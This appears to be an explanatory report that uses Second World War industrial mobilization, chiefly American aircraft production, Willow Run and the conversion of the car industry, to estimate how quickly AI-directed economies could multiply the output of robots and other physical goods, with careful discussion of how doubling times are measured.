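# Wartime industrial mobilization as a guide to how fast AI could scale up physical production

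## The question and why the Second World War is used to answer it

Industrial mobilization is the switching of a country's factories, workers and materials to war production. The largest cases on record come from the Second World War, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Germany and Japan turned much of their industry over to aircraft, tanks, ships and ammunition within a few years. Historians study these mobilizations to explain how the war went. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence now study them for a rate: how fast a large economy can multiply its output of a physical product when it tries as hard as it can. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and its risks, drew the comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues use it in *AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years of AI, and so does Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly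 could robots scale up?*

All of them address roughly the same question. If AI systems could do the planning, engineering and management that people now do, and do it better, how many months or years would an economy under their direction need to multiply its output of robots, weapons, power plants or chips? Software can be copied almost instantly, but a robot needs motors, metal, sensors and a factory to put them together. Shulman told Patel that many people can picture a very clever system on a server but have trouble picturing how it would change industry or military power.

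Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages: human workers under AI direction, then factories that robots run without human labour, then machines on a very small scale. An "industrial explosion" is the accelerating growth that begins once robots and factories can make more robots and factories. Wartime factories never made their own workers, so the war is most useful as a guide to the period before that growth begins. In this period of AI-directed mobilization, AI systems plan and manage a rapid build-up, and people, robots or both carry it out.

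### Why the speed matters

Much of the interest in how fast AI could expand production comes from a worry about power. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes an explosion in production capacity among the developments that might give a leading state such an advantage, with missile defence as an example. A nuclear arsenal deters because some of the missiles would get through. Robot factories might end that deterrence by building thousands of interceptors for every missile.

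The value of a head start depends on how fast output doubles. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of an economy that doubles every year, where a two-year lead means four times the production. In general, if the leader and follower start from the same size and grow at the same pace once they begin, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of 2 raised to the power (lead ÷ doubling time). A two-year lead therefore means 7 per cent more output if the doubling time is twenty years, about that of the modern economy according to *AI 2027*, and sixteen times the output if it is six months.

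A slow build-up also gives other states time to act. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if military capability improved only gradually, rivals could start their own projects and keep rough parity, or could use coercion or force to stop a project if they saw early where it was heading. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, makes a similar argument about the AI systems themselves, that when progress takes months or years, several projects may be advancing at once and none gets far ahead. Bostrom sorted possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence into three ranges of length, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, gives as decades or centuries, months or years, and minutes to days. The length of the transition affects which responses are feasible. Wartime-style industrial build-ups fall in the middle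 range, which leaves time to respond but perhaps not enough to respond well.

Production speed is only one of the factors that matter. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive lead would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, and four times as many artillery shells would not do that. Pimpale notes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, so an attacker using one could do without the factories. There is also a dispute about whether early leads last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts the view that rivals invest, imitate and catch up with the view that a leader in AI could entrench its position for good. An advantage of studying production speed is that there is some history to check estimates against.

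### Estimating from past cases

The wartime comparison relies on a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can serve as a first estimate for it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting from such a set because people who plan a project by thinking through its details tend to be too optimistic. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) refers to Kahneman's example of a team he belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in eighteen to thirty months. When asked about similar teams he had known, one member recalled that those that finished at all had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

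The forecaster therefore starts with the base rate, which is the typical outcome for the class, and then adjusts it. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, sets out the steps: collect similar past projects, work out how the variable in question tends to behave in them, then ask whether the current project is more or less risky. For AI, the base rate is how fast output grew in the war, and the adjustment is how much AI direction would speed up or slow down that growth. Because the two are separate, someone who distrusts the adjustment can still use the base rate.

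The method has a well-known weakness. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach observed in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) reprints, that a single event belongs to many classes and that each may give it a different probability. Growth rates have the same problem. *AI 2027* gives several reference points for a robot economy. The modern economy doubles in about twenty years, a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some insect populations double in weeks. The first and last differ by a factor of several hundred. Forethought reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* prefers the comparison with Waymo's driverless taxis, which already work but will still take years to spread because factories and regulatory approval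 take time.

There is also no rule for choosing the right reference class. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a trade-off between having many cases and having cases that closely resemble the new one, since requiring closer resemblance leaves fewer cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) strongly defends reference class forecasting but concedes that it can miss outcomes outside all historical precedent. Anyone who thinks an AI-directed economy would be such an outcome will treat the wartime rate as a starting point and expect to adjust it substantially.

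### What makes wartime mobilization a natural candidate

Ordinary growth figures reflect how much customers wanted to buy at least as much as how fast factories could have expanded. The AI question is how fast an economy can expand production when demand is not a limit. The countries fighting the Second World War were close to that position because their governments put munitions (all weapons and military equipment, including aircraft, ships and vehicles) ahead of nearly everything else.

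Wartime governments also paid for expansion. A company that doubles its plant in peacetime may be left with empty buildings when orders fall. The American government took over much of that risk, largely through the Defense Plant Corporation, an agency that financed factories and leased them to private firms. A law of September 1940 also allowed the president to place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over plants that refused, and further powers in 1942 let officials divide scarce materials among users. In February 1942 the country stopped making civilian cars. The Soviet state already owned its factories and could order one moved from Ukraine to the Urals.

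American agencies also recorded munitions production month by month from the middle of 1940, so researchers can calculate growth rates for individual products over specific periods of the war. Few other industrial surges of that size left such good figures.

The Second World War is a weak reference class in Kahneman's sense, though, because five or six countries make a poor statistical distribution, and they were all in the same war, some of them supplying the others. The resemblance to AI also depends on politics. If a government gave AI planners emergency powers, the build-up would resemble that of 1942, but if it relied on private firms and ordinary permits, the pace might be closer to Waymo's. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes that both the United States and China create special economic zones and waive the red tape inside them.

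### Measuring growth and its sources

Two quantities make build-ups of different lengths comparable. The output multiple is output per year at the end of a period divided by output per year at its start. The doubling time is the time output takes to double:

doubling time = length of the period ÷ log₂(output multiple)

Suppose a country's lorry production rises from 500 a year to 4,000 a year over three years. The output multiple is 8. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, its base-2 logarithm is 3, and the doubling time is three years divided by three, or one year.

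That figure is an average, so it can hide changes in the pace of growth. For example, production might have risen from 500 to 2,000 lorries a year in the first year and taken another two years to reach 4,000. In that case, output doubled every six months in the first year but only once in the next two. A forecaster who carried the one-year average forward for another two years would predict 16,000 lorries a year, while the recent pace points to 8,000.

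The source of the growth also matters. Conversion switches existing factories, workers and materials from one product to another, as when a car plant starts making aircraft engines. Expansion adds factories, machines and workers that did not exist or were not employed before. Productivity growth gets more output from the same workers and machines, through better designs, better methods or practice.

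In the lorry example, suppose that converting tractor works multiplied the labour and machinery devoted to lorries by 4, that new plants and workers raised that total by a quarter, and that output per unit of labour and machinery rose by 60 per cent. Output would then have grown eightfold over three years (4 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 8). If there were no more tractor works to convert and the other two sources carried on as before, output would only double in the next three years, so the doubling time would go from one year to three. Robot production could slow in the same way. Todd expects car factories to provide the early capacity, and expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot, when manufacturers have used up the existing factories and must build more.

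Slack, meaning workers and plant that are idle when a mobilization begins, also complicates the comparison. A country with slack can expand for a while without reducing other production. The United States had plenty in 1940, when unemployment was still high after the Depression, while the Soviet Union had very little in 1941. An AI-directed build-up that began at full employment would lack this source of easy early growth, unless automation had put large numbers of people out of work.

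### The war in outline

The American build-up began well before America was at war. In the spring and summer of 1938, France and Britain were alarmed by German rearmament and short of modern aircraft. France ordered fighters from American manufacturers, and Britain ordered patrol bombers and trainers. War broke out in Europe in September 1939. That November, Congress lifted its embargo on selling arms to countries at war, provided they paid cash and transported the goods themselves, and Allied orders grew.

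The United States began rearming on a large scale in 1940. Germany attacked France and the Low Countries in May, and within a week President Roosevelt asked for an industry able to build 50,000 aircraft a year, a target many people at the time considered a fantasy. France fell in June. From March 1941, under the Lend-Lease programme, the United States supplied Britain and later the Soviet Union without demanding immediate payment.

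Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and within months had overrun much of its industrial west. Soviet authorities moved machinery and workers east by train and reassembled factories in the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, bringing the United States fully into the war. American civilian industry had only partly converted to war production by then, and conversion became widespread in the first half of 1942.

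Total American munitions output peaked in late 1943, and aircraft output peaked in March 1944. Soviet and German arms production also peaked in 1944. The American aircraft peak came almost six years after the first French order and a little over two years after Pearl Harbor.

### From the war to an estimate for AI

Getting from this record to a figure for AI takes several steps, and most of them depend on the ones before.

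1. Choose what to count and when to start counting, since both can change the output multiple severalfold.
2. Work out the rate in the two main cases, American aircraft and Soviet arms, which began from very different positions.
3. Separate conversion, expansion, productivity growth and the use of slack.
4. Find the bottleneck at each stage, meaning the input whose shortage limited total output, and judge how much central coordination helped to relieve it.
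5. Test the resulting rate on production surges since the war.
6. Set it beside the published AI estimates that start from wartime conversion, and beside models of an economy that needs no human labour.
7. Adjust it, up or down, for what direction by AI would change.

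## Choosing what to count and when to start counting

American aircraft production doubled about every ten months between 1939 and 1944, while the whole economy took more than five years to double. Both figures describe the same mobilization, so a forecaster who wants to apply a wartime growth rate to AI has to decide which one is relevant.

The weight of aircraft built in a year rose 64-fold from 1939 to 1944, which is six doublings in sixty months, or one every ten months. Total manufacturing output roughly tripled between 1938 and 1943, which is about 1.58 doublings in sixty months, or one about every 38 months.

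The best source for munitions output is the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), the annual report of the agency that directed American war production. It reports that output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $61.3 billion in 1944, with both years valued at the unit costs of August 1943. For gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* provides an inflation-adjusted series, which nearly doubles between 1939 and 1944.

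| American output | Period | Output multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, by value | 1939–44 | about 70 | 10 months |
| Aircraft, by weight | 1939–44 | 64 | 10 months |
| Military aircraft, by number | 1939–44 | 45 | 11 months |
| All munitions | 1941–44 | 7.2 | 13 months |
| All manufacturing | 1938–43 | about 3 | 38 months |
| Real GDP | 1939–44 | 1.9 | 64 months |

Narrow measures grow faster because a small industry can take resources from the rest of the economy. The War Production Board estimated that war output, in 1939 dollars, rose from about 9 per cent of the national total in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1944. Its share rose 4.4-fold and total output rose 1.2-fold, so war output rose 5.4-fold. Non-war output fell by a fifth over the same three years. Such growth cannot continue for long, because a sector with 40 per cent of output can grow only another 2.5-fold by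 taking over the rest of the economy.

### The baseline

Sources differ on the starting level even for a single product. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes for 1939, while the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* gives 2,141 military aircraft and Harr's *Industry and World War II* (1965) gives 2,250. The lowest count may leave out aircraft built for Britain and France, which were then the industry's main customers. All three put peak annual output at roughly 95,000 or 96,000.

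Output therefore rose 105-fold from the lowest baseline and about 43-fold from the highest. The doubling times are much closer, at 8.9 and 11.1 months, because halving the baseline adds only one doubling to a period that already contains five or six. This is a good reason to compare mobilizations by doubling time. But the choice of baseline still matters in forecasts, because another five years at these rates would again multiply output by 105 or by about 43.

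A new product has almost no baseline. The War Production Board counted three B-29 heavy bombers in 1942 and 1,161 in 1944, a 387-fold increase in two years and a doubling time of under three months. Most of that increase is the ordinary difference between building prototypes and running a factory. Humanoid robots, or any other machine that manufacturers have only begun to make in series, could show a similar jump without an unusual mobilization.

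### The start date

The Aircraft Industries Association also printed monthly figures, so growth can be measured from different starting dates. The table below shows growth up to March 1944, when the number of aircraft built per month peaked. The row for 1938 uses that year's monthly average.

| Start | Months to March 1944 | Multiple by number | Doubling time | Multiple by weight | Doubling time |
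|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 68 | 61 | 11.5 months | no figure | no figure |
| July 1940 | 44 | 16 | 10.9 months | 44 | 8.1 months |
| December 1941 | 27 | 3.8 | 14.1 months | 7.9 | 9.0 months |

Each date is defensible, as the start of foreign orders, of large-scale American rearmament or of America's own war. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, calculates that less than 5 per cent of real military spending for 1940–45 had taken place by Pearl Harbor. Aircraft production was well ahead of overall spending. The monthly weight of aircraft produced had risen more than fivefold between July 1940 and Pearl Harbor, doubling about every seven months, faster than in any comparable period afterwards.

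Anyone who dates the effort from Pearl Harbor should therefore use the output of December 1941 as the baseline. Combining the famous 64-fold increase with the 27 months between Pearl Harbor and the peak would give a doubling time of four and a half months, which is far faster than the rate over any 27-month period in the monthly record.

Single months are also erratic, so an average over several months is a safer starting point. Monthly aircraft production by weight fell from 2.3 million pounds in July 1940 to 1.7 million in September, and starting from September shortens the doubling time from 8.1 months to 7.1.

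The end date also affects the result. Monthly output by weight was a fifth lower in December 1944 than in March, so measuring from Pearl Harbor to December gives a doubling time of 13.5 months, compared with 9 months to the March peak. Much of the decline was due to lower demand. The War Production Board reports that every quarterly aircraft schedule in 1944 was lower than the one before, partly because fewer aircraft were being lost in combat than planners had expected. The March peak is the better end date for this report because the question about AI is how fast production can grow when demand doesn't limit it.

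A forecast that begins with a decision, such as a government ordering a crash programme in robots, should count time from that decision so that it includes the lead time, the delay between an order and the first useful output. If factories are already delivering when the forecast begins, the count can start later, but the forecast should then also use the higher baseline.

### Prices

Aircraft can be counted or weighed, but combining them with ships and ammunition into one total requires prices, and wartime prices are a poor guide. Unit costs fell as manufacturers gained practice, and they fell furthest for some of the products whose output grew most, so the choice of which year's prices to use can considerably change the measured growth in total output.

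The measured growth of the same factory output depends on the prices used to value it. Suppose a country makes 10 bombers at $1 million each and 10,000 lorries at $1,000 each. A few years later it makes 200 bombers, which now cost $500,000 each, and 20,000 lorries at the old price. Total spending has risen sixfold, from $20 million to $120 million. At the first year's prices, output has risen elevenfold, from $20 million to $220 million. At the later prices, it has risen eightfold, from $15 million to $120 million.

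The War Production Board valued every year's output at August 1943 costs, so that a fall in cost would not look like a fall in output. Harrison (1990), in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945*, found that the official Soviet index did have this problem. It followed values, so it greatly understated growth in volume.

The 70-fold figure for aircraft by value has a different weakness, which is that its 1944 total includes items its 1939 total leaves out. The Aircraft Industries Association valued American production in 1944 at $16.7 billion, including spare parts and experimental work. The 1939 total of $231 million covers only aircraft and engines, and gives a multiple of 72. Adding spare parts and experimental work raises the 1939 total to $279.5 million and lowers the multiple to 60. This second comparison is fairer, although it still values 1939 output at 1939 prices and 1944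 output at 1943 prices. The doubling time is about ten months either way.

The effect is larger with GDP. Between 1941 and 1944, real output grew by 50 per cent according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, but by only 22 per cent according to the War Production Board's wartime estimates. The first figure implies a doubling time of five years and the second more than ten. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two sources adjusted for price changes, because the Board's figures before that adjustment rose by 66 per cent.

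No adjustment for price changes is fully satisfactory. To express the output of 1944 in 1939 dollars, a statistician has to estimate what a B-29 would have cost in 1939, when nobody could buy one. The government was the only American buyer, so no market price showed what a bomber was worth compared with the cars and refrigerators the country had stopped making. Under price controls, official prices can also stay low while goods run short or get worse, which makes measured inflation too low and measured growth in real output too high.

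Controlled prices also hid what materials were worth to producers. Field describes builders who could not get enough structural steel and developed wooden roof supports for factories instead. The official price of steel did not reflect the shortage. He argues more generally that the wartime mix of products, and the scarcities that shaped it, were specific to those years.

### Quality

Counting physical units avoids prices but treats a trainer and a heavy bomber as equal. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, notes that the aircraft of 1944 were generally much larger and more complex than those of 1940. It reports that the number of military aircraft rose nearly 16-fold between those years, while their combined weight rose 45-fold. The number of engines also rose about 16-fold, but their total horsepower rose 27-fold.

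Aircraft production grew faster by weight than by number, mostly because factories shifted to heavier aircraft. The Aircraft Industries Association's totals work out to about 4,000 pounds per military aircraft in 1940 and 11,500 in 1944, including spares. Counting aircraft therefore understates the growth in production, but weight does not capture all of it either.

A better radar set or a more reliable engine may add no weight. Some aircraft were also counted before they were ready for use, because they still had to go from the factory to modification centres to be fitted with guns, armour or radios. Counting robots or chips by the unit can also miss improvements in quality. If each generation improved on the last, a forecaster would get a faster growth rate by counting the hours of human work the robots replace or the calculations the chips perform.

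### Selection

Writers tend to choose aircraft because output grew so fast, but a rate based on the most successful product will be too high for a typical one. According to Federal Reserve indexes reprinted in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, aircraft output rose 28-fold between 1939 and 1944, shipbuilding 17-fold and industrial chemicals a little over threefold. Steel output almost doubled, and clothing output fell by 5 per cent.

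The War Production Board's figures for 1941 to 1944 vary even more. Landing craft tonnage rose 189-fold and synthetic rubber 90-fold, while refined copper grew by about 1 per cent. Someone using these figures to forecast robot production would not know whether it would grow like landing craft or depend on an input that grows as slowly as copper did.

The growth rate also depends on which countries we count. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces estimates of combat munitions output for six powers, valued at 1944 American prices. American output rose 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling every ten months. The six powers' combined output rose 5.5-fold over the same period, doubling every 19 or 20 months.

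The United States accounts for almost all of the difference in growth between the winners and the losers. Production grew 7-fold in the four Allied powers in the estimates, against 3.3-fold in Germany and Japan, but without the United States the Allied figure is 3.4-fold. The United States had hardly begun to rearm in 1940, when Germany was already producing four times as many munitions.

Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, tries to reduce the influence of these different starting points. He expresses each country's war output as a percentage of its own peak and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. In its usual form,

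output = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where t is time, m is the midpoint of the climb and b measures its steepness. Growth is close to exponential at first, has slowed to half its initial rate by the midpoint, and approaches zero near the ceiling. The United States had the steepest curve, but Britain in both world wars and the Soviet Union were not far behind. Germany was the exception, with a rise so gradual that the curve barely fitted. On this evidence, much of America's lead in growth rates came from its low start.

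### Matching the measure to the question

A workable rule is to use a wartime measure whose share of the economy started and ended close to the product's shares at the start and end of the forecast. Aircraft went from about 1.5 per cent of American output in 1941 to about 8 per cent in 1944, so they are a reasonable guide to one product that starts small, such as robots or missile interceptors. Total munitions are a better match for a whole sector, such as all military equipment, and the slower average of the six powers is a useful check. For claims about the entire economy, the appropriate measure is GDP, or manufacturing if the claim concerns industry alone.

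Some forecasts need more than one of these rates. Suppose robot production starts at 0.1 per cent of total output and doubles every ten months, as aircraft production did. Ignoring growth in the rest of the economy, it would reach 8 per cent after 6.3 doublings, or a little over five years. Another 2.3 doublings would take it to 40 per cent, the share of American output that all war production made up in 1944. After that, robot production could not keep doubling every ten months for long unless the whole economy also grew far faster than it did in the war.

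## How American aircraft output grew, step by step

A new American aircraft assembly plant took 31 months on average to go from the start of construction to full production. It delivered its first acceptable aircraft after about 18 months and needed another 13 to reach the planned rate. These averages come from *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

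### Foreign orders

Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, mostly trainers and older combat types. A British order for 200 Lockheed Hudson bombers was the largest any American aircraft maker received between the wars. Harr reports that Lockheed's only other business at the time was a batch of transports for Japan. A company executive later said that without the Japanese order, the factory would have been empty and the British would hardly have dared to place theirs.

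In March 1940 Britain and France asked to buy the newest American combat aircraft, which the US Army Air Corps wanted for itself. Its commanders agreed to wait for their own deliveries because foreign orders would expand factory capacity. By September Britain had taken over the French orders and planned to buy more than 14,000 aircraft in all.

Britain and France also committed $72 million by the end of June 1940 to extending American aircraft plants and speeding up production. Britain added another $51 million by February 1941. The two countries' orders roughly quadrupled America's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before its own programme began.

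*The Army Air Forces in World War II* cautiously suggests that this foreign spending brought the production peak forward by as much as a year. No calculation supports the figure, but the growth in floor space makes it believable. Aircraft, engine and propeller plants had 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 and 25.5 million two years later. Foreign money paid for about 6.3 million of the 16 million square feet added.

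### The hundred days

On 16 May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. In the 100 days to 20 August, the War Department placed contracts for only 343 combat aircraft. The department was slow even when it had the money. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, it had signed contracts for 33 of them.

The delay came from a dispute over who would bear the risk. At the end of June, Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also objected to tax rules that would have made them spread the cost of a new plant over sixteen to twenty years, when nobody knew how long the orders would last. In early October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years.

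Almost five months had passed since Roosevelt's call. Companies could use part of that time, because from mid-August officials let them buy jigs, dies and other production equipment before signing contracts. This equipment cost more than the new buildings.

### The Defense Plant Corporation

Government planners thought the programme would need 200 per cent more floor space and 400 per cent more workers, according to Macias (2005). Even with the new tax rules, many companies and banks would not finance expansion on that scale. The government offered loans, as well as deals in which it would repay the full cost of a plant in five annual instalments and then take ownership. Most often it built the plant itself, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased it to a manufacturer.

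Between 1940 and 1945 the government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants. Some of that money was poorly spent. A plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two transport aircraft before the war ended.

Builders finished some factories in as little as 30 days. At one Chrysler plant, they saved steel by using reinforced concrete, poured into forms that rolled from one section of the building to the next. But the army's air arm spent only 35 per cent of its plant money on buildings and 61 per cent on machinery and equipment. Machines could also arrive long after a building was finished. *The Production Record* notes that Martin's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half by then.

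When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered an aircraft, and none reached full production before 1943. Most production in the first year of the war came from older plants with new extensions. Twelve of these older plants produced more than half of all airframes by weight between 1940 and 1944 (an airframe is an aircraft without its engines). The rapid growth before Pearl Harbor therefore came from enlarging factories that already made aircraft.

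### Converting the car industry

Officials had hoped that car companies would make aircraft parts on machines they already owned. The companies were reluctant because their business was the best since 1929, and none would give up its place in the market by converting plants unless its competitors did the same. So the government paid for new factories. Packard used an empty plant for its engine contract and Ford built a new one beside its River Rouge works, so even the earliest engine contracts did not displace car production.

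People also disagreed about how much of the car industry could switch to war work. The car companies said 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could be converted, while machine-tool makers and union leaders said half. Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. By June 1942, about five months after the government stopped passenger-car production, 66 per cent of the industry's machine tools were in war work.

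The war work in that result included military lorries, which needed little conversion. Lorries and other vehicles had made up most of the industry's military output in 1940 and 1941. The companies' low estimate was still about right for aircraft engines. Ford's existing tools met only about 10 per cent of the tooling needs of its aircraft-engine plant, and toolmakers had to build the rest from scratch.

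A Ford V8 car engine of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower, weighed nearly 7 pounds per horsepower and rarely ran above 22 per cent of its maximum power. An aircraft engine produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower, weighed 1 or 2 pounds per horsepower and regularly ran at full power. To make an aircraft engine, machinists had to cut away much more metal and work to finer tolerances, and mistakes were dangerous. About 3,000 of the 15,500 people at Ford's engine plant were inspectors.

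Airframes were even less like cars. A B-25 bomber had about 165,000 parts, not counting its engines and equipment, while a car had about 5,000. Many of the bomber's parts were thin aluminium sheet. According to General Aviation News, engineers from Consolidated, which designed the B-24 bomber, had to warn Ford's engineers not to make parts fit by enlarging drilled holes, which they could do with car fenders.

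Drawings existed for only about 80 per cent of the B-24 bomber, and some of them contradicted each other. Skilled mechanics building aircraft in small batches had been able to fill in what was missing, but Ford was hiring people who had never built an aircraft. Its engineers therefore redrew the whole bomber, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

Aircraft companies did most of the final assembly, and the only outsiders to assemble aircraft on a large scale were Ford and a division of General Motors. Car makers built well over half of the engines, and several of them supplied airframe sections. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the car industry's main contribution was its managers and engineers, with machinery and buildings less important. Todd expects car factories to provide the first large capacity for building robots. If robots need mostly new tooling, as aircraft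 engines did, a converted car plant may save less time than its size suggests.

### Willow Run

The government first asked Ford to make B-24 parts for other companies to assemble. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated in San Diego and found workers assembling bombers outdoors, where the sun distorted the parts. He could not guarantee that precise parts from Ford would fit aircraft built that way. Ford offered to build complete bombers on a moving line instead, and Sorensen promised one bomber an hour.

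The army issued letters of intent in February 1941. Planners soon enlarged the project to 200 complete aircraft a month and 150 kits of parts for assembly elsewhere. The site was farmland 35 miles west of Detroit. Most of the dates below come from *Chronology*, a list of events at the plant, and from The Henry Ford.

| Date | Months from groundbreaking | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1941 | 0 | Groundbreaking |
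| September 1941 | 5 | First parts, made in finished sections of the building |
| 10 September 1942 | 17 | First complete B-24 |
| Around the end of 1943 | about 32 | First month with 200 complete aircraft (estimate) |
| March or April 1944 | 35 or 36 | One B-24 every 63 minutes |
| 28 June 1945 | 50 | Last B-24 |

The date when the plant reached its planned rate is an estimate based on delivery totals. Ford delivered 6,791 complete B-24s, 5,476 of them in 1944 and 1945, so it had delivered 1,315 by the end of 1943. The thousandth came on 3 November 1943, so the plant delivered roughly 315 in the last two months of that year, or about 160 a month. Over the next eighteen months it averaged about 300 a month. It therefore probably first delivered 200 complete aircraft in a month around the turn of the year.

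Sources also disagree about peak monthly output. The Henry Ford gives 453 aircraft in April 1944, while *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives 428 in August. The higher figure may include some kits. By either count, Ford came close to Sorensen's goal of a bomber an hour about three years after groundbreaking.

The plant did so badly in its early months that critics called it "Will it Run". It produced only 56 aircraft in 1942. A Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated, and in September 1943 army officials seriously suggested that the government take over the management. The plant struggled partly because it was hard to find and keep workers at a rural site. It already employed 22,435 people in June 1942, and that August state police evicted workers who were camping nearby in unsanitary conditions. The first public housing for workers didn't open until February 1943.

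Willow Run's timing was close to the average for a new assembly plant. It took 17 months to produce its first aircraft, compared with an average of 18, and about 32 months to reach its planned production rate, compared with an average of 31. Ford started production later than most airframe makers, but many of the others were expanding plants already in operation. Much of the plant's poor reputation probably came from how much Ford had promised.

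Monthly output rose from 37 aircraft in January 1943 to 453 in April 1944, by the museum's figures, doubling about every four months. That rate leaves out the 21 months between groundbreaking and January 1943, during which the plant produced very little. Ford was planning for 650 aircraft a month in September 1944, but the government limited further growth by cutting its orders because it now wanted the larger B-29.

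### Design changes and modification centres

Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24. Even a change that sounded simple could require a lot of work. When the Navy asked for more guns on its Wildcat fighter, the manufacturer had to issue more than 4,000 engineering orders, according to Harr. He also counts 24 versions of a single Pratt & Whitney engine, none completely interchangeable with the others.

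Manufacturers asked the government to freeze its designs. The Air Corps considered it, but combat kept exposing weaknesses, and different theatres of war needed different equipment. An air force that had frozen its 1940 fighter designs might have ended up with thousands of obsolete aircraft.

The industry compromised by building aircraft in blocks, or groups with identical equipment, so the line could run without interruption, according to Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing*. Pilots then flew the new aircraft to modification centres, where mechanics added the latest changes. For example, early B-17G bombers left Boeing's Seattle plant with an outdated tail-gun position, which a centre at Cheyenne, Wyoming, replaced. That centre opened in January 1942 and altered 5,736 of the 12,677 B-17s built, according to Hangar Thirteen. Airlines ran many of the early centres because the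 aircraft companies were too busy.

Modification centres accounted for an estimated 25 to 50 per cent of the labour that went into military aircraft. In one case near the top of that range, mechanics spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. The work was slow because mechanics had to take apart finished aircraft, often in the open air.

However, the staffing figures make such a share hard to believe for the whole industry. *The Production Record* gives the centres a little over 45,000 employees at their peak, equal to between 3 and 4 per cent of the 1.3 million that the main airframe, engine and propeller contractors had in December 1943. The higher range may describe heavily modified types such as bombers, or include work at the army's own depots, which also altered large numbers of aircraft.

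The centres also made aircraft take longer to be ready for use. General Aviation News reports that more than 900 new B-24s were waiting for modification in January 1945. The air force did not risk moving more of the changes back to the assembly line until the summer of 1944, when production was safely on target.

### Building, tooling and reaching full rate

The Army Air Forces in World War II gives average times for several ways of adding capacity.

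| Task | Average months to full production |
|---|---|
| Expand a plant already in production | 21 |
| Convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 |
| Switch a working plant to a different aircraft | 28 |
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 |

Converting an engine factory took about as long as building one, because making the special machinery took about as long as putting up a new plant. The 28 months for switching a plant from one aircraft type to another overstates the lost production, since the plant usually kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one.

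For a new assembly plant, the time divides roughly as follows:

- **Building:** one to six months before production could start in at least part of a factory, judging by the fastest cases and by Willow Run. Complete plants took longer, and in 1940 the Air Corps allowed up to twenty months for one.
- **Tooling:** about a year more, up to the first acceptable aircraft at 18 months. Much of this work overlapped with construction, because companies ordered tools before the buildings were ready.
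- **Reaching full rate:** another 13 months, while managers trained workers, fixed faulty parts and waited for suppliers.

This last stage was easy to underestimate. In December 1942, nearly two years after the government signed contracts for them, the bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 per cent of capacity or less. By then the country was beginning to have more munitions factory space than it could use.

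These times don't include designing the aircraft. Every type that the American army's air force fought with was in production or development before Pearl Harbor, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II* (The Army Air Forces in World War II). Excluding the long-delayed B-17, the dates in *The Production Record* give an average of four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft for models begun before 1939, and three years for later ones. The fastest, the P-51 fighter, took two years. A forecast for a new robot therefore has to include design time, most of which can be left out for a robot already in series production.

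### A product that started from almost nothing

The United States had no large synthetic rubber industry to enlarge or convert. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of the country's supply of natural rubber. The government paid for new chemical plants, again largely through the Defense Plant Corporation, and private companies ran them.

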